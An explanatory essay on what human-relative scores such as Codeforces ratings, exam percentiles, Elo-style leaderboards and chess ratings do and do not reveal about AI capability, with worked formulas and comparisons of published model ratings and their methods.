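# What human-relative rating scales can and cannot tell us about AI capability

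## What a human-relative score measures

A human-relative score shows where an AI system's result falls among those of people who took the same test or contest. Examples include chess ratings, exam percentiles, olympiad medals and ranks in programming contests. The score depends on these people, called the reference population, as well as on the system, so the same answers earn a lower place when the people are stronger.

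Developers report such scores because raw marks mean little to outsiders. Few readers could interpret 9,279 points on a set of programming problems, but most have some idea of how hard it is to beat 99% of a group of practised programmers. Many of the best-known scores come from programming contests, partly because a computer can grade every answer and partly because thousands of people attempt the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports OpenAI's progress on Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests. GPT-4o was rated 808, at the 11th percentile (higher than 11% of contestants), and the later o3 was rated 2,724, at the 99.8th percentile.

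### One result in several forms

The same performance can appear as a raw score, a rank or percentile, or a rating. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a language model of that name, gives points, rank and rating for each of forty Codeforces contests from 2025. The researchers ran the model on the contest problems, allowed it up to eight submissions per problem, and estimated where it would have finished among the people who entered. The contests below show how much the three measures can diverge. Division 1 is for stronger contestants and Division 2 for weaker ones.

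| Contest | Points | Estimated rank | Entrants below | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 999 (both divisions) | 9,278.75 | 43rd of 12,647 | 99.7% | 3,076 |
| Round 997 (Division 2) | 9,378.75 | 1st of 18,823 | over 99.9% | 2,198 |
| Round 1004 (Division 1) | 2,681.25 | 145th of 1,030 | 85.9% | 2,666 |

Points are the most direct measure of the model's work. In Round 999 the model earned all its points on six problems and none on the other five, and anyone with the problem set can look up which ones. But points can't be compared across contests. The model scored 100 more points in Round 997 than in Round 999, yet its rating for Round 997 is almost 900 lower.

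A rank corrects for difficulty, since everyone faced the same problems, but it depends on who competed. The gap between first out of 18,823 and 145th out of 1,030 is smaller than it looks, because the 1,030 were stronger contestants. Percentiles have the same limitation. OpenAI's o1-ioi, which the company tuned for contests, stood at the 98th percentile on Codeforces but at the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly programming contest for school students.

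The ratings in the last column are meant to correct for the strength of the field as well. Each is a performance rating, the rating at which an entrant would be expected to get that single result. The correction is limited because any very strong entrant would probably win against a weak field, so a win there cannot show how strong the entrant is. NVIDIA's model came first in ten of the forty contests, all in Division 2, and those wins earned it ratings between 2,007 and 2,260, well below the rating it got for coming 145th in Division 1.

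A rating also doesn't show which problems a model solved, so it can hide a complete failure on the hard ones. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of early 2025 and gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high a rating of 2,116, in the top 1.5% of human contestants. The model solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

### Places and distances

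Test designers call a score criterion-referenced when it compares a result with a fixed standard, as in a driving test, which everyone can pass. They call it norm-referenced when it compares a result with other people's results, as in a race, which only one runner can win, even if all the runners are slow.

Human-relative scores are norm-referenced, though some of them look like fixed standards. For example, the threshold for a gold medal at the IOI was 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have earned gold only in 2026. The difficulty labels on Codeforces problems are another example. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) explains that a problem has a difficulty of 2,000 if a contestant rated 2,000 has a 50% chance of solving it. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's rating from the problems it solves,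 without entering it in a contest, but the scale is still based on human results.

A rank doesn't show how far apart competitors are. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialised version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human scored 498.27. The model worked on the problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. It would still have ranked first if it had led by one point instead of 37. Similarly, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model ranked 23rd among human contestants on Codeforces, but that rank doesn't show how close the model was to 22nd place.

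Percentiles have the same problem, and it gets worse towards the top. According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, a Codeforces rating of 1,600 puts a person in the top 11% of active participants, 2,400 in the top 1%, and 2,700 above roughly 99.9%. Going from 2,400 to 2,700 therefore raises the percentile by less than one point. Whether 300 rating points is a small difference depends on what a rating point represents, which the rating formula defines.

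### How an Elo rating works

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has Rb, the expected score of A is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

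A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so E is the share of the points that A should take over many games. With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and E is 0.5. If A leads by 200 rating points, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 76%. A lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 91%. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of A's expected score to B's by ten.

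Contests with thousands of entrants can use the same formula by treating every pair of entrants as a match won by whoever finishes higher. The 300-point gap between 2,400 and 2,700 is substantial by this measure, since the stronger contestant should finish ahead about 85% of the time. Among the models that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tested, similar rating gaps also correspond to much smaller percentile gaps near the top of the table. DeepSeek R1 (1,442) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1,334) were 108 rating points and 12 percentile points apart. Near the top, o4-mini-high (2,116) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,992) were 124 rating points apart, which predicts an advantage of almost the same size, but less than one percentile point apart.

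After a game, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. A player rated 200 points above their opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, so if K is 20, a win adds 20 × (1 − 0.76), or about 5 points, and a loss subtracts about 15. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A player whose rating is too low keeps scoring higher than expected and gaining points until the expected scores match the results.

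This procedure does not take account of any skill outside the games. Adding 1,000 to every rating in a chess federation would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Ratings can therefore be compared directly only within one pool of players. In April 2018, for example, the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2,366 with FIDE, the international federation, and 2,473 with the American one. The 107-point gap does not reflect a difference in her skill. An AI system can be placed on a human scale only if it plays people in that scale's pool, or opponents whose own ratings come from that pool.

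The formula is also an approximation. Statisticians who checked Elo's original model against chess results found that weaker players do somewhat better against stronger ones than it predicts. This matters when a system's rating is far above those of almost all its opponents, because the prediction is then based on very few upsets.

### Leaderboards that borrow the name

Many of the "Elo" scores in AI news come from comparisons with no human competitors. The best-known source is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Since people only judge the answers, a score ranks a model relative to other models.

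The site began with Elo's rule of updating after every vote. In December 2023 LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran it, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of curve but fits all the votes at once. LMSYS said that the ratings had become much more stable. Arena's *FAQ* still describes the method as similar to Elo, and the arithmetic is similar. For example, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fits such ratings to Arena votes on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one that a voter prefers the higher-rated model.

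AA-3D, another Elo leaderboard, ranks AI systems on 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it in November 2026 with a score of 1,271, 67 points ahead of the next model, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). If AA-3D uses the usual 400-point scale, Fable should win about 60% of its comparisons with the runner-up. The score doesn't compare Fable with people, so it would be a mistake to conclude anything about Fable from the fact that an American chess player rated 1,271 would be in Class D, well below a typical club player.

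A ranking of models against each other cannot show whether any of them is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues think voters' standards rose as better models came out, and they find the rise within individual voters as well as among newcomers. The stability of relative scores can be seen as a point in their favour, but it also means that a model can keep its rank while more people find its answers unacceptable. The ratings in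 *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* would not reflect that change, because the calculation leaves out the "both are bad" votes.

### From a score to a claim about ability

People who hear that a model has a Codeforces rating of 2,700 usually infer that it is skilled at contest problems, then that it is a good programmer or reasoner in general, and then that it could do a programmer's work unsupervised. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence when the contestant is an AI system. For a human contestant they are often a fair guess, because we know a good deal about what else such people can do.

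The score itself can be unreliable. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Elo Lies* that DeepSeek's R1 model was first reported to have a rating of 2,029, while a later report gave the same version 1,530. Taken literally, the gap means that the model should beat itself about 95% of the time. They trace differences of this size to chance variation between runs and to test settings that developers often leave unreported.

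To say that a system is skilled at a kind of task is to make a claim about problems it has not yet met, and one contest is weak evidence for that claim. Under a single procedure, NVIDIA's model earned ratings from 1,882 to 3,830 across its forty contests. More contests reduce this kind of noise, but they do not help if the questions are unrepresentative. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

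Inferring general ability from a score raises the question of construct validity, which is how far the score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. "Reasoning" can't be observed directly either. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that AI researchers mostly report test results as if they were the capability itself. Kearns also found that when social scientists applied the statistical methods of intelligence research to many models' scores at once, the "capabilities" they identified were often stand-ins for model size. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct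 validity.

Predictive validity, by contrast, is how well a test score forecasts performance outside the test. Establishing it requires both test scores and later performance for the same systems. A contest could measure algorithmic problem-solving very well and still forecast little about maintaining a company's software, if that work depends mostly on other abilities. A test could also forecast well without measuring the ability it is named after, perhaps because larger models do better at nearly everything. Fewer than 10% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, so most of them are far from the work that people want to forecast.

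Some direct evidence on autonomous work is now available alongside the scores. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. By type of work, it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users. A manager could not have learned from the agents' contest ratings alone which of those two jobs to delegate.

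## How a model gets a programming-contest rating

A person earns a Codeforces rating by entering live contests, usually over months or years. Developers get most of their models' ratings from simulations instead. They give a model problems from past contests, work out where it would have finished, and convert that place into a rating. A few systems have competed live, including the one Ginsburg entered in the 2026 IOI, but the IOI awards points and medals, not ratings.

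### From programs to a place in the standings

A Codeforces contestant submits a program, and the site runs it on hidden tests. The program must pass all of them to solve the problem. In many rounds, a problem is worth fewer points as the contest goes on, and each wrong submission on a problem that the contestant later solves deducts 50 points. The Codeforces user raoxj estimates that a solution in the last minute of a three-hour round earns about 52% of the full score.

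*Solvita* (2026), a paper about a system of cooperating AI agents for contest programming, describes a strict way to simulate taking part in a contest. The system received the problems at the start of one uninterrupted session, which was as long as the official contest. A problem counted as solved only if Codeforces' judge accepted the program before the contest closed. The researchers then took the official standings, removed people without a rating, and placed the system just below everyone who had done better.

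Time is hard to simulate fairly, because a model can work on every problem at once. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says o3 would have received a higher rating if it had been scored on its real thinking time on a large enough cluster. OpenAI also allowed ten submissions per problem and ran each submission on the full set of tests. Human contestants see only the results of a preliminary set during the contest, so o3 had slightly better feedback than they did.

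A model's rating also depends on how the contest site treats failed attempts. A commenter on raoxj's post argued that a model that needs hundreds of submissions per problem would score very low on Codeforces. On AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, the same model could still finish ahead of everyone who solved fewer problems, even if it was the slowest of those who solved the same number.

### From a place to a rating

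The Elo formula gives each opponent's chance of finishing ahead of an entrant with rating R. The sum of those chances is the number of people who should finish ahead, and adding one gives the entrant's expected rank:

expected rank = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((R − Ri)/400))

Here Ri is the rating of opponent i, and the sum runs over all opponents. A higher R lowers every term, so at most one value of R fits a given rank. A computer finds it by starting with a trial rating, calculating the expected rank, and raising or lowering the rating until the expected rank matches the actual one.

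Suppose a model competes against five people rated 1,200, 1,400, 1,600, 1,800 and 2,000, and finishes third. Two people finished ahead of it, so the five people's chances of beating it must add up to two. This happens at R = 1,712, where the chances are about 5%, 14%, 34%, 62% and 84%. The table gives the model's rating for every place it could finish, both with the "1 +" and without it, since some papers leave it out.

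| Place among six | Rating from the equation | Rating without the "1 +" |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | no finite value | 1,961 |
| 2nd | 1,961 | 1,712 |
| 3rd | 1,712 | 1,488 |
| 4th | 1,488 | 1,239 |
| 5th | 1,239 | no finite value |
| 6th | no finite value | no value |

In a field this small, beating one more person can raise the rating by about 250 points. In a larger field, a middle place gives a much more precise rating. With 100 people at each of the five ratings, finishing 201st gives a rating of 1,712, and moving up one place adds only about two points.

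Ratings estimated from the top places are imprecise even in a large field. In the same field of 500 people, second place gives a rating of about 2,864 and third about 2,743, because near the top, halving the expected number of people ahead takes about 120 rating points however many people entered. Both estimates are also more than 700 points above the strongest opponent, so they depend on the formula's predictions for very unequal opponents. The chess results described earlier suggest that those predictions are less reliable.

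A winner has no finite rating, because the opponents' chances of beating the winner would have to add up to zero, and at any finite rating every opponent has some chance. A program still has to return a number. *Solvita*'s program searches between −500 and 5,000, so its answer for a winner depends on where the search stops. Zheng and colleagues describe a search capped at a maximum rating. A cap close to the best human's rating would explain why NVIDIA's model got only 2,007 to 2,260 for its ten Division 2 wins, since a near-top finish among thousands of people should give a much higher rating.

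The official formula, which Codeforces' founder published in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015), includes the "1 +". The first English version left it out, and he added it six days later. *Solvita* writes the same equation as rank − 1 = sum. Zheng and colleagues write rank = sum, which gives every entrant the rating for one place lower. With thousands of entrants, this hardly changes ratings in the middle of the field, but it gives winners a finite rating.

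OpenAI's method chooses the single rating that makes the model's ranks in all the test contests most probable. For one contest, this gives the same rating as the equation above. Over several contests, the estimate stays finite unless the model wins every one. *Solvita* instead averages a separate rating for each contest, so whenever the system comes first, the average includes an arbitrary upper limit.

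A person's Codeforces account rating depends on earlier contests as well as the latest one, whereas a model's performance rating for a contest depends on that contest alone. After each contest, the site calculates the place that the person's old rating predicted and takes the geometric mean of that and the actual place. Someone who was expected to come 16th and came 4th is treated as having come 8th, because 8 is the square root of 16 × 4. The site then finds the rating that matches 8th place and moves the person's rating halfway towards it, with small corrections against inflation. *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System* (rng_58, 2017) estimates that about 25% of the new rating comes from the latest contest and the rest from earlier ones, so one very good contest moves an account rating only part of the way towards the performance rating for that contest.

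### Ratings from problem difficulty

Researchers can also estimate a model's rating from the difficulty ratings of the problems instead of the contest standings. On the scale described earlier, a model that solves 75% of the problems rated 2,000 should have a rating of about 2,191. When the problems vary in difficulty, they look for the rating that best explains which ones the model solved. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* adds a prior to this method, which is an assumption made before seeing any results about which ratings are plausible.

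*OpenDeepThink* (2026), a paper on choosing the best of many answers by comparing them in pairs, uses such a prior. It is a bell curve centred on 3,100, roughly the published rating of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a standard deviation of 500. Solving a problem raises a model's rating, as a win does in a contest, so the results alone would set no upper limit on the rating of a model that solved every problem. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then partly reflects the researchers' assumption about the model's strength.

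*OpenDeepThink* estimates one rating from 20 independent answers to each problem and another from the single answer that its selection method picks. The difference between the two ratings shows how much the selection contributes. The paper also recalculates the rating on 1,000 random samples of the problems, drawn with replacement, to get a 95% interval.

This method ignores speed and failed attempts, so it comes closer to measuring which problems a model can solve. But time pressure on people still affects the difficulty ratings. raoxj points out that a problem may get a higher rating as the sixth in a combined round than as the third in a Division 1 round, because people reach it with less time left. The higher rating would overstate the problem's difficulty for a model that doesn't run short of time.

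### How much the method changes the result

In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released CodeElo, a benchmark with a published procedure for rating models on Codeforces. The team submitted each model's programs to the site's own judge, allowed up to eight submissions per problem, and compared the results with the human standings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1,578, and the next two models got 1,261 and 710. OpenAI had rated o1-mini at 1,650, according to a list in the comments on sberens's Codeforces post about the o1 models. The two ratings are fairly close, but later work found much larger differences.

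Zheng and colleagues tested how much such ratings depend on the procedure. They collected 260 problems from 37 contests held between February and September 2025. Codeforces limits automated submissions and keeps its official tests private, so they had language models write additional test inputs and used the official solutions to find the correct outputs. This produced 13,691 test cases, though wrong programs may still have passed. They tested five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each experiment used eight of the contests, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions.

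The first experiment changed only the order of submissions. When a model has written several programs for a problem and one is correct, it gets no penalty if the correct one is submitted first, but a penalty for every failure if the correct one is submitted last. The largest difference in rating was 394 points, an extreme case for Qwen3 on one Division 2 contest. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference rose from 17 points to 70 as the number of programs per problem increased from three to nine. A developer that allows more attempts therefore has more reason to report their order.

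Changing the division had a much larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, the easiest, a gap of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 averaged 2,388.5 in Division 1 and 1,500.5 in Division 4. An accurate rating method would give the same model similar ratings in every division. Part of the gap probably comes from the small sample, since each average covers two contests. Part may also come from an upper limit on the ratings. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 had exactly the same average in Division 4, as would happen if both had reached that limit.

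In the third experiment, the researchers ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in one run and 1,483 in another, a difference of 349 points. Kimi K2 varied much less, with all three averages between 1,919 and 1,948. Ratings for a single contest could vary even more. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem of a Division 1 contest in one run and none in another, and its two ratings for that contest were 1,348 points apart.

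Differences like these could explain why DeepSeek-R1 has two published ratings, 2,029 and 1,530. But Zheng and colleagues do not say which contests either rating is based on, so we can't tell from their study what caused the gap.

### The published ratings

The table lists ratings that developers have published since 2024.

| Model | Rating | Published | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
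| GPT-4o | 808 | 2024 | Simulated contests, up to ten submissions |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 2024 | Simulated contests |
| o1 | 1,673 | 2024 | Simulated contests |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 to 2,214 | 2024–25 | Simulated contests, with three ways of selecting answers |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 2025 | Twelve simulated contests, up to ten submissions |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3,455 | February 2026 | 222 problems, one attempt |
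| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 3,206 | April 2026 | Rating only, on the model card |

OpenAI's figures are the easiest to compare with each other because the company used broadly the same method to produce them. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that OpenAI simulated the contests and allowed ten submissions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* adds that the test contests took place after the models' training data ended. OpenAI also checked that its method recovered the known ratings of human contestants from their results.

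Even within this series, a rating depends on the system around the model as well as the model itself. The o1-ioi model started with a rating of 1,807. Its rating rose to 2,092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and to 2,214 with the full selection procedure, which grouped similar programs and ranked the groups. The model was the same each time, so the 407-point gain came entirely from the choice of programs to submit.

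Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced the rating of 3,455, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the test. The 222 problems came from Codeforces contests held between April and October 2025, and all had a difficulty above 1,500 according to clist.by, a site that tracks programming contests. The model had one attempt at each. The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) noted that Google labelled the result "No tools", meaning the model could not run its programs to check them. Both limits were stricter than o3's, since o3 could test its code and submit ten times.

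Google DeepMind doesn't explain how it turned the results into a rating, and it doesn't mention human standings or time penalties. Leaving out the easier problems would make it difficult to place the model in the original standings, so the company may have used the problems' difficulty ratings instead. In that case, 3,455 means something different from o3's 2,724, and the 731-point gap can't be used to predict how the two models would do against each other. The model was almost certainly much stronger than o3 at contest problems, but exactly how much stronger is uncertain.

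DeepSeek lists ratings of 3,206 for its own model, 3,168 for GPT-5.4 and 3,052 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but does not explain on the model card how it obtained them. ForkLog, a news site, reported the 3,206 rating in April 2026 and described the model as on par with GPT-5.4. That seems fair, because a 38-point lead means finishing ahead about 55% of the time, and even Kimi K2, the steadiest model Zheng and colleagues describe, varied by 29 points between runs.

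Ratings at this level also depend on very few people. MikeMirzayanov gives the example of a 2015 contest in which the top contestant, tourist, had a rating of 3,503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Another contestant, rated 3,029, had an expected place of about 10.7. A gap of almost 500 rating points therefore corresponded to about nine places, and one extra failure on a hard problem could lower a model by several places.

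### Does a 2,700 rating mean solving 2,700-rated problems?

When OpenAI first announced o3's rating as 2,727, raoxj argued that a model could earn it without solving problems near that difficulty. People usually solve problems at their own level late in a contest, when those problems have lost much of their point value. A model that solves easier problems almost at once keeps nearly all of their points, and might match a 2,700-rated person's total without solving the hardest problem that person solved.

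To test the idea, raoxj took eight recent contests and calculated the score a person needed in each for a performance rating of about 2,727. The calculation assumed that a model solves problems in order of difficulty, on the first attempt and within the first minute. In the three contests open only to Division 1, such a model had to solve problems rated 1,600 to 1,700 every time and have a 69% to 83% chance of solving one rated 2,100 to 2,400. raoxj concluded that the rating reflected the reasoning skill of a person rated about 2,200 to 2,300. Assuming one wrong submission per problem raised the required chances but did not change which problems the model had to solve.

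The argument shows that a contest rating can reward speed as well as problem-solving, but its main assumption did not apply to o3. According to OpenAI's later paper, o3 had received typical human scores for the problems it solved, which removed most of the advantage of answering instantly.

The paper also lists o3's result on every problem in the twelve test contests. The table below groups these results by problem difficulty and compares them with the Elo formula's prediction for a contestant rated 2,724.

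| Problem rating | Problems | Expected number solved | Solved by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,400 | 57 | 56 | 54 |
| 2,400–2,600 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2,700–2,900 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| 3,000 and above | 24 | 1 | 3 |

So o3 solved more problems at its own level than its rating predicts, but it did not need to solve such problems in every contest. In three of the twelve, it solved none rated 2,700 or higher.

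To get these results, OpenAI also generated 1,162 answers to each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose up to ten for submission. On the eleven problems rated 2,700 to 2,900, a single answer was correct about 29% of the time on average. o3 solved eight of these problems, including one for which only nine of the 1,162 answers were correct and the scoring function still included a correct one among the ten. The 2,724 rating applies to this whole procedure, so a user who asks the model for one answer should expect weaker performance.

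The difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which problems o3 would solve. On two problems rated 2,700 in the same contest, o3 produced correct answers more than 1,000 times out of 1,162. On a problem rated 2,000, which a person rated 2,724 should solve about 98% of the time, it produced one correct answer and failed the problem. Lowering o3's rating to 2,300, as raoxj's argument would suggest, would not fix this, because it would make o3's successes on the hard problems even more surprising.

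### What a well-reported rating would state

To compare two ratings, a reader needs to know which contests each one used, with their dates and divisions. The dates also help the reader judge whether the problems could have been in the training data and whether the human contestants might have used AI. A report of a rating should say whether the official judge or a substitute set of tests checked the programs. It should also give the number of submissions, their order, and the rule for assigning submission times, because these affect the model's place in the standings.

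If the calculation uses human standings, the report should give the equation, say how it combines contests, and explain what happens when the model comes first. If the calculation uses problem difficulties, the report should say where those came from and state any prior. In both cases, it should say how many answers the system generated and how the system chose among them. Ideally, it would also give a second rating for the model without that selection, as *OpenDeepThink* does.

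Finally, the rating needs a margin of error. *Solvita* calculates one from the spread of the ratings across contests. For example, if a system's ratings have a standard deviation of 400 points, the standard error of their average is about 115 points after twelve contests and 63 after forty. Zheng and colleagues also recommend repeating the whole test, since a model may do much better in one run than in the next. OpenAI's account of o3 covers most of the other items in detail, including the result on every problem, but gives no margin of error for o3's rating of 2,724.

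## Chess ratings and the pool of opponents behind them

One model's published ratings can differ more in chess than in programming contests, even though the model plays real chess games and nobody has to estimate where it would have finished. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1,149 on one leaderboard, 1,869 on another and 2,201 in a research paper. If these were the ratings of three players in one pool, the strongest would be expected to score about 99.8% of the points against the weakest.

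### From games to a rating

To place a model on an existing scale, researchers have it play opponents with known ratings. These anchors are mostly engines, programs that only play chess. The researchers then find the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the model's actual total score.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, used Dragon, an engine with 25 skill levels. Level 1 has a rating of about 250 on Chess.com, a large playing site, and each further level adds 125. A model that scored 20 out of 30 against level 3, at 500, would get a rating of 620, because a lead of 120 points gives an expected score of two thirds. Their formula for the uncertainty of a rating simplifies to:

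standard error = 174 / √(Σ E(1 − E))

Here E is the model's expected score in one game, and the sum runs over all games. E(1 − E) is 0.25 when the players are equal and close to zero when one of them almost always wins, so lopsided games add little information.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, based Gemini's rating of 2,201 on 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1,978 to 2,865. A player rated 2,201 should score about 10 points in those games. One more win would have added about 46 rating points, and the formula above gives a 95% interval of roughly 175 points either way. The researchers wanted more games, but one game with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

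An engine's strength depends on how much it is allowed to search, so an anchor must specify the search limit as well as the engine's name. In this list, Stockfish is rated 1,978 when it examines 10 positions per move and 2,838 when it examines 3,000.

The method also fails for a model that loses every game, for the same reason that a contest winner has no finite rating. The small chess model C1-4B lost all 32 games, and the paper gives it a rating of 514. Two other models have exactly the same rating, so 514 is probably a floor in the calculation.

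### Why chess has several scales

FIDE rates players at in-person tournaments. Lichess and Chess.com each rate their own members, with separate ratings for fast and slow games. The LLM Chess leaderboard, which grew out of Kolasani and colleagues' work, warns readers not to compare Chess.com ratings with FIDE's.

ChessBenchLLM, another leaderboard, rates models on the scale for Lichess's slow "classical" games and estimates FIDE ratings from survey data. The table shows four of its entries. Eubos and Maia-1900 are engines. "Effort" is a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers.

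| Player | Lichess classical | Estimated FIDE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos | 2,357 | 2,265 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2,178 | 2,040 | 138 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | 2,037 | 1,825 | 212 |
| Maia-1900 | 1,816 | 1,560 | 256 |

The difference between the Lichess ratings and the FIDE estimates grows at lower ratings, so subtracting a constant will not convert one scale into the other. The two scales also predict different results for the same game. Gemini at high effort should score about 89% against Maia-1900 by the Lichess ratings and about 94% by the FIDE estimates.

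Titles can also mislead when they are used to interpret ratings from a different pool. A grandmaster must have reached a FIDE rating of 2,500, but the median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz (fast-game) rating of 2,730, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. A Lichess blitz rating of 2,500 is below even the median of 2,560 for international masters, who rank one title below grandmasters.

An engine that never changes can have very different ratings in different sets of games. Maia-1100 imitates people rated about 1,100. ChessBenchLLM fixes Maia-1100's rating at 1,628, based on its classical games on Lichess. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100* lists it at 1,979, based on another set of games.

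The best engines get their ratings almost entirely from games against each other. In March 2026, Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of 3,653 on CCRL, an engine-only list. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, had a FIDE rating of 2,840 a few months earlier. No games connect the two lists closely enough for these ratings to be compared directly. If they could be, Carlsen should score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. A 20-game match would not settle Stockfish's rating on the FIDE scale either. Carlsen should score 1.3 points against an engine whose true FIDE-scale rating was 3,300 and 0.2 points against one at 3,653, and two lucky draws would add enough to the lower score to make the two nearly equal.

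A program's rating can differ widely depending on whether it plays people or other programs. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Lichess (Blitz)* lists a neural network with 270 million parameters that plays without searching ahead. Its Lichess rating was 2,895 from games against people and 2,299 from games against other programs. One possible reason is that people and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so there are few games to keep the two groups' ratings on the same scale. Another is that people resign lost positions, while programs play on and can benefit if the network makes a late mistake.

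### Three ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro

The lowest of Gemini's three ratings comes from ChessBench, which is separate from ChessBenchLLM. *ChessBench* (2026), an essay that Anthropic's model Claude wrote about the leaderboard in July, gives the leaderboard's top five ratings. The next table compares three of them with the two Lichess-anchored sources.

| Model | ChessBench | ChessBenchLLM, high effort | Bhaskar and colleagues, high effort |
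|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,149 | 2,178 | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,119 | 378 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,029 | 1,148 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1,587 | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 735 | 1,822 |

The two Lichess-anchored ratings for Gemini almost match, but that may be partly luck, since the same two sources differ by 484 points on GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,087 on Luna. ChessBench and ChessBenchLLM differ in more than their anchors. If anchors were the only difference, the gaps between models would be about the same on both leaderboards, but GPT-5.5 is 30 points behind Gemini on one and 1,800 behind on the other.

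Rules about illegal moves explain part of this. On ChessBenchLLM, a model that tries an illegal move gets one more attempt, and a second illegal move loses the game. Gemini's first attempt is legal 99.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.7%. If the errors are spread evenly, about 11% of Gemini's 40-move games would contain an illegal attempt, compared with 41% of Sol's. A leaderboard that allowed no second attempt would therefore lower Sol's rating far more than Gemini's. The penalty can also outweigh a difference in skill. On 5 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played a program that picks its moves at random, winning one game by checkmate and losing another through illegal moves.

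The essay on ChessBench attributes the low ratings there to illegal moves. Its "coherence" score multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. Gemini's score is 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. Even if it forfeited all of those, Gemini could still score up to 81%, which would put its rating about 250 points above its opponents'. Forfeits alone could therefore hold a strong player down to 1,149 only if its opponents were rated around 900. Against equal opponents, they would lower its rating by only about 70 points. GPT-5.4's results are also evidence against the essay's explanation, because it has the highest coherence on the list, 0.915, but a lower rating than Gemini.

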